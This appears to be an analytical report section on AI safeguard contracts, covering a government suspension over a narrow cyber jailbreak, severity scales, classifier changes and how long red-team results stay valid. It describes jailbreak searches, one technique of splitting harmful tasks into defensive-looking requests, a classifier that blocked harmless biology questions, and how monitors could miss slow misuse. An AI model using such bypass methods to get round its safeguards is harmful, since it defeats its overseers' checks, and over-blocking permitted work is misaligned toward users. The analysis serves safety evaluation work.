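| Response to a bypass | Monitor, judge its severity and repair it | Repair it immediately or withdraw the model |

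If Anthropic's account of the finding is right, its claim about universal jailbreaks held but fell short of what the government wanted. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, Anthropic's guarantee allowed histories in which somebody finds a narrow bypass, while the government's requirement excluded them. Anthropic's contract therefore did not refine the one the government needed, and more hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would not have changed that.

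The exploit code shows a second ambiguity, about what the safeguards were supposed to guarantee. Anthropic's defence relied on a guarantee to withhold abilities that other models lack, which still holds because other models can write the same exploit. But a reader of its launch claims could reasonably have expected a guarantee to block a list of activities, which fails as soon as the model writes an exploit that the list forbids.

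The US government and Anthropic could have agreed before 9 June which findings would justify a suspension. The government had helped to red-team the safeguards, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release several times without objection.

The government could not reasonably have demanded perfect safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, and report that many experts know of no technical way to prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic objected that if the whole industry had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. An administration official partly answered this objection by telling Axios that other models fell below the bar that Mythos had set. But requiring models above that bar to have safeguards nobody can bypass would amount to banning their general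 release, and a government that wants such a ban should say so before launch.

### The repair and its 99% figure

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The June figure is a block rate for one known technique. It does not measure how often the classifier stops a reworded version or a different method, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it is based on. Even for the same technique, a developer would need about 299 attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the block rate is at least 99%. The classifiers have also changed since June, so the figure may not describe the current product.

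By Anthropic's own argument, the repair did little to reduce risk. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stop the request. The repair was more valuable if Anthropic is wrong and the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 has.

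The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted. A company whose security plan relies on Fable 5 to repair its software gets a weaker guarantee from the updated safeguards than from the old ones, while the government gets a stronger one. The same change can therefore refine the contract for one module that relies on the safeguards and break it for another.

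### Two draft severity scales

During the suspension, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

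Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth measures how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponization depends on how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability on how easily an attacker can obtain it.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

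The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 21 December. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum intends the scale to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. Its four factors closely match Anthropic's, but each runs from zero to three. Tom's Hardware reports that the first two measure severity and the last two likelihood, and that the Forum advises against relying on the scale during the comment period. A score of zero still calls for ordinary security practice.

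The table gives rough estimates, based on public information, of how Amazon's finding would score under Anthropic's draft and how AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 would score under the Forum's version.

| Axis | Amazon's finding (Anthropic's draft) | AISI's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks (Forum's version) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if weaker models really match it | 3, since the model seemed to lose no hacking ability |
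| Breadth or scope | Not counted | 3, if they work across unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Not counted | 0 to 3, because OpenAI does not say how much skill they need |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Not counted | 0, because AISI had privileged access |
| Result | CJS-0 | 6 to 9 points out of 12 |

The actual outcomes did not match these scores, since the first finding led to a suspension and the second did not prevent a release. But the administration would have scored Amazon's finding very differently. If the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, its capability gain could be 4, the maximum on Anthropic's draft scale. Using the scale, the two sides could have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a test to settle the disagreement.

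### Severity levels as a trigger for notice

A safeguard contract could use these levels to specify when the safeguards team must warn the owners of modules that rely on the safeguards. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, and a severity level could make that word precise.

To set the trigger, a relying module has to convert levels into damage. Suppose a cyber version of Heron has the same limit of $5 million of added damage a year, a CJS-1 jailbreak adds $100,000 of expected damage for each month it works, and each further level multiplies this by five.

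| Level | Added damage per month | Time to use up $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | $100,000 | 50 months |
| CJS-2 | $500,000 | 10 months |
| CJS-3 | $2.5 million | 2 months |
| CJS-4 | $12.5 million | 12 days |

With these numbers, a CJS-1 finding could wait for a routine report, but a CJS-4 finding would have to suspend the guarantee at once. The contract should also require adding up the damage from jailbreaks that are open at the same time, because ten at CJS-2 would do as much damage as two at CJS-3.

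Notice should come before the final score, though. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing one report, longer than the table allows for a CJS-4 jailbreak. And if the duty to notify started at CJS-1, Anthropic would not have had to warn the government about Amazon's finding, because Anthropic considered it to show no capability gain. A better clause would require notice of any credible report within 24 hours, with a provisional score, and use the final level to decide what happens next.

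The developer also shouldn't make the final decision that a jailbreak scores zero, because it has an interest in avoiding the higher levels. The contract could name an outside evaluator, such as CAISI, to compare the jailbroken model with both weaker models and the unsafeguarded version. The evaluator would have to repeat the comparison when the baseline changes. A jailbreak may score zero only because a rival's model offers the same help freely, and if the rival improves its safeguards, the jailbreak becomes more useful to an attacker.

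## Changes to Fable 5's safeguards and the expiry of test results

Within three months of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic had changed most of what outsiders had tested. It replaced the cyber classifier on 1 July to end the government's suspension and rewrote the biology classifier in August. On 1 September it released a new model, Fable 5.1, with different rules on cyber work and data retention. A safety case that cites the June tests describes a version Anthropic no longer offers.

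### The August biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. In June an outside tester, seconds0, sent it 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including every question on high-school biology. The tester warned that these rates applied only to the configuration at the time of the test, because Anthropic could change the classifier without changing the model.

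Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in more detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

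Anthropic disclosed much less about harmful requests. It verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate for either version. Those rates can't be worked out from the 85% figure, for the same reason that OpenAI's tenfold increase in blocking couldn't show how much harmful activity still got through.

The new classifier may well be better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, as Anthropic believes. But Anthropic also moved the boundary closer to dual-use material, which narrows the safety margin. A jailbreak that could unlock only harmless requests in June might now unlock dual-use ones.

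The model that answers blocked requests has changed too. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. By August they went to Opus 5, so a risk assessor who had estimated how much help a blocked user could still get would need to redo the estimate.

### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* advertises 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It later describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, partly because users are now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some of the improvement therefore comes from allowing work that the old rules blocked. If such work accounted for 30 of every 100 old interventions, and the total fell to 40, the other interventions fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%.

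Anthropic still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That reasoning is weaker for open-source software, where both sides have the source code. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do before the June suspension was find vulnerabilities. If they worked from source code, they would no longer need a jailbreak to do that.

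Anthropic also changed how long it keeps data. At launch it required 30-day retention of all traffic, even for customers with earlier zero-retention agreements. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* explains that this was meant to defend against misuse and cyberattacks, and that customers pushed back. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud and by default leaves human review to the customer. It will arrive in phases from this autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

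The real-time classifiers still run for these customers, but slow misuse becomes harder to detect. Suppose a monitor flags an account after 20 suspicious requests, and an attacker sends two a day. With 30 days of history, the monitor flags the account on the tenth day. If records last only a day, the monitor never flags the account unless the developer keeps a running count of suspicious requests without storing the conversations.

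### Which earlier results still apply

If a classifier only becomes looser, every jailbreak that beat the old version still works, but a failed search for jailbreaks on that version is no longer evidence about the product. If the classifier only becomes stricter, the failed search still counts as evidence, but the old jailbreaks may no longer work. Retraining rarely makes a classifier only looser or only stricter, so these rules can help decide what to retest first but can't replace testing.

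| Change | Contract term altered | Earlier results that still apply | Results that need repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cyber classifier, 1 July | Guarantee | Probably the June tests in which attacks failed | False-alarm rates |
| New biology classifier, 7 August | Guarantee | Jailbreaks that already worked | Failed jailbreak searches, block rates and false-alarm rates |
| Vulnerability discovery allowed, 1 September | Scope | Results for activities that are still forbidden, if the classifier is otherwise unchanged | Any score that counted finding vulnerabilities as harmful |
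| Zero retention for some customers, 1 September | Assumption that Anthropic holds 30 days of traffic | Tests of the real-time classifiers | Tests of detection across conversations |
| New model, 1 September | Component version | None without a rerun | Capability, refusal and whole-system tests |

One of the June results came from an external partner that tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests. That result probably remained valid under the stricter July classifier, but it expired when Anthropic changed both the model and the classifier in September.

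Anthropic repeated some of its cyber tests. One of them, described in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, uses an automated attacker that can query the model 400 times, sees what the safeguards block, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. The old scores were no longer comparable because Anthropic had removed two tasks from this test, added seven and upgraded the grader, so it also reran the test on Fable 5. It found the two models about equally robust.

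Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, this supports an average search time of at least about 25 hours with 95% confidence. The bug bounty before Fable 5's launch ran for more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, which supported a minimum of about 334 hours. A contract that accepted only the new search could therefore guarantee only a much shorter search time, even if the safeguards are just as strong. The comparison is rough because Trajectory Labs' testers were trying to reproduce particular exploits.

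The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one because it consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which the new policy permits. Under the June rules, the same transcript might have counted against the safeguards. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten led to a working exploit with help from a weaker model.

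There is less evidence for the biology safeguards. The system card has a section on the robustness of the cyber safeguards but none on that of the biology classifier. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same ones it deployed with Fable 5, although it had rewritten Fable 5's classifier in August. With the production safeguards off, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic expects the other layers to help make up for this, but any guarantee about the layers' joint failure rate would need a new test.

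### Dates, events and indicators

An expiry condition can be a date, an event or a measurement. A date is the simplest, and a 90-day limit, for example, forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. This is useful because attackers improve their methods without disclosing it, though the length of the limit is always somewhat arbitrary.

Events that can make a test result expire include a new model, a new classifier, a published jailbreak and the arrival of stronger attack tools. A developer knows about the first two in advance, so it should account for them before they affect any module that relies on the result. The arrival of stronger attack tools is the hardest to recognise. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a retest by Anthropic's own staff would renew the claim only for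 attackers as skilled as those staff, and would not show whether the safeguards hold once others acquire AISI's methods.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, recommends measuring safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a metric with a limit and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the limit, that casts doubt on the claim, even if no accident has happened.

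Heron's developer could send 1,000 varied harmful test requests through each product surface every day. If 1% normally get through, each surface will average about ten a day. Suppose the contract suspends the claim when 20 or more get through on any surface in a day. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year on each surface. If the miss rate tripled to 3%, the alarm would go off on the first day about 98% of the time.

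Counts of known misuse are a much slower indicator. The attackers in every case in Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. This is mildly reassuring about Fable 5, but the cases run only to August, when the model had been public for less than three months.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that connects a safety case to the current state of the system. The software combines safety performance indicators with automated checks of the argument, so that a change in the product or in a measurement triggers a review of the claims that depend on it. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for offensive cyber capabilities. Such software would have flagged the August classifier change at once, but it can't produce the new evidence, and it monitors only the parts of the system that someone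 has included.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The software flag that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so an indicator based on the logs would not have revealed the gap.

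Anthropic missed the gap in its February 2026 Risk Report, a scheduled review of this kind of risk, because it hadn't considered those platforms. Sending harmful test requests through every platform would probably have exposed the gap within a day. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse but concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

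This claim had never been true for that traffic, so strictly speaking it didn't expire. The duty to notify should therefore also cover errors discovered in past claims. Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and every module that had relied on the original estimate would need the same correction.

### What the EU code and developers' policies require

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring expiry conditions. A developer that signs the code must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. It must update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been materially undermined, for example after a serious incident. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the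 developer must finish it before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

A mitigation that proves weaker than expected would therefore require an update if the argument depended on it. But the developer is the first to judge what is material, and could regard a new classifier as routine maintenance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, has a hypothetical developer reassess its whole framework at least once a year or when something material changes. Classifiers can change in a week, so a yearly reassessment is far too infrequent to keep the evidence about them current.

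Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, explaining how the model changes the previous risk assessment. It also publishes a broader risk report at regular intervals. Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring other developers to publish a new system card for each major new capability and a risk report at least every six months. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic promised to monitor whether the report's main points still held.

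These schedules don't require Anthropic to publish new measurements when only a classifier changes. The August Risk Report came out on 14 August but covered the period to 15 July, three weeks before the new biology classifier. In the September system card, Anthropic still refers readers to that report to explain why it considers the risk from known biological weapons low.

The same card has a better example of how to handle updates, in its section on the risk that Claude itself acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic goes through the numbered claims in the Risk Report and states which ones the new model affects. For instance, it acknowledges that its alignment assessment is somewhat weaker evidence than before because staff had used the new model for less time. A safeguards team could update its module in the same way.

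### One claim from June to September

Suppose the 40-hour test behind Heron's contract took place on 10 June, so the contract expires by 8 September. The developer then makes a change like the one Anthropic made in August, and an outsider reports a jailbreak in September.

| Date | Event | What the risk assessors may assume | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Testers find a universal jailbreak after 40 hours | An average search of at least 13 hours | Use the figure in the risk estimate |
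| 7 August | A looser classifier goes live without a new test | Nothing about search time | Count Heron as unsafeguarded, or ask for the old classifier back |
| 21 August | Two new searches succeed after 30 and 40 hours | At least 14 hours, under the same assumptions | Restore the estimate |
| 20 September | An outsider reports a universal jailbreak | No protection against anyone who might have it | Count novices as having unrestricted help |
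| 24 September | The developer confirms a repair | Provisionally, the 14 hours again, because the repair only blocks more | Order a new test |

The assessors' limit is $5 million of added damage a year, and unrestricted help to novices adds about $274,000 a day. Counting Heron as unsafeguarded for the 14 days in August, when nobody had shown that anything was wrong, uses up $3.8 million of the limit. The four days in September use another $1.1 million if every novice has the jailbreak at once, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the year.

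The developer could have avoided the August gap by running the two searches before it released the classifier, or by going back to the June classifier, whose evidence was valid until 8 September as long as the model stayed the same. A contract should name such a fallback in advance, because a relying team without one will be tempted to keep using the expired figure. The developer couldn't choose when the September lapse happened, and could only limit how long it lasted.

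### How often to retest

Retesting costs money, but stale evidence can conceal a failure. Let c be the cost of a test, r the daily chance that the claim silently becomes false, and D the damage for each day it stays false. With a test every τ days, a failure goes unnoticed for about τ/2 days on average, so the total daily cost is roughly

c/τ + rDτ/2.

It is lowest when

τ = √(2c/(rD)).

If a test costs $50,000, the claim fails once in 200 days on average, and each day of failure adds $274,000 of damage, Heron's developer should test about every 9 days. If only a tenth of novices ever get the jailbreak, the interval is 27 days. Heron's 90-day limit looks too long in both cases. The formula assumes that a test finds every failure and that repairs are immediate. Retesting is worth less if attackers have private jailbreaks that the testers can't find.

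A full test after every change is impractical. Before releasing a model with dangerous biological capabilities, a developer following METR's example framework must verify that red teamers cannot find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. Testing each of Anthropic's three rounds of changes between 1 July and 1 September for 2,000 hours would have taken three years of expert work. A developer that retrains its classifiers daily, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' example, would spend about $18 million a year even if each test cost $50,000.

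Developers can use a quicker check to decide which changes need the full test. The developer sends the same 1,000 stored attacks to the old and new classifiers and counts the attacks that only one of them stops. Suppose the new classifier misses 12 attacks that the old one stopped, and stops 3 that the old one missed. The block rate has fallen by only 0.9 percentage points, but two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3.5% of the time, which is enough reason to run the full test.

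Each update should be compared with the last fully tested version. If the check allows each daily update to lose a tenth of a percentage point against the previous day's version, the classifier can lose nine points in 90 days without failing. Rerunning stored attacks can't renew a claim about how long attackers take to find new ones, so a classifier that passes still needs fresh human testing at intervals.

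Someone also has to decide whether a change is big enough to end the contract. thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore their own thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. A safeguards team with a launch date has the same incentive to call a change minor. The owners of the module that relies on the contract should decide, since their estimate will be wrong if the safeguards team is wrong.
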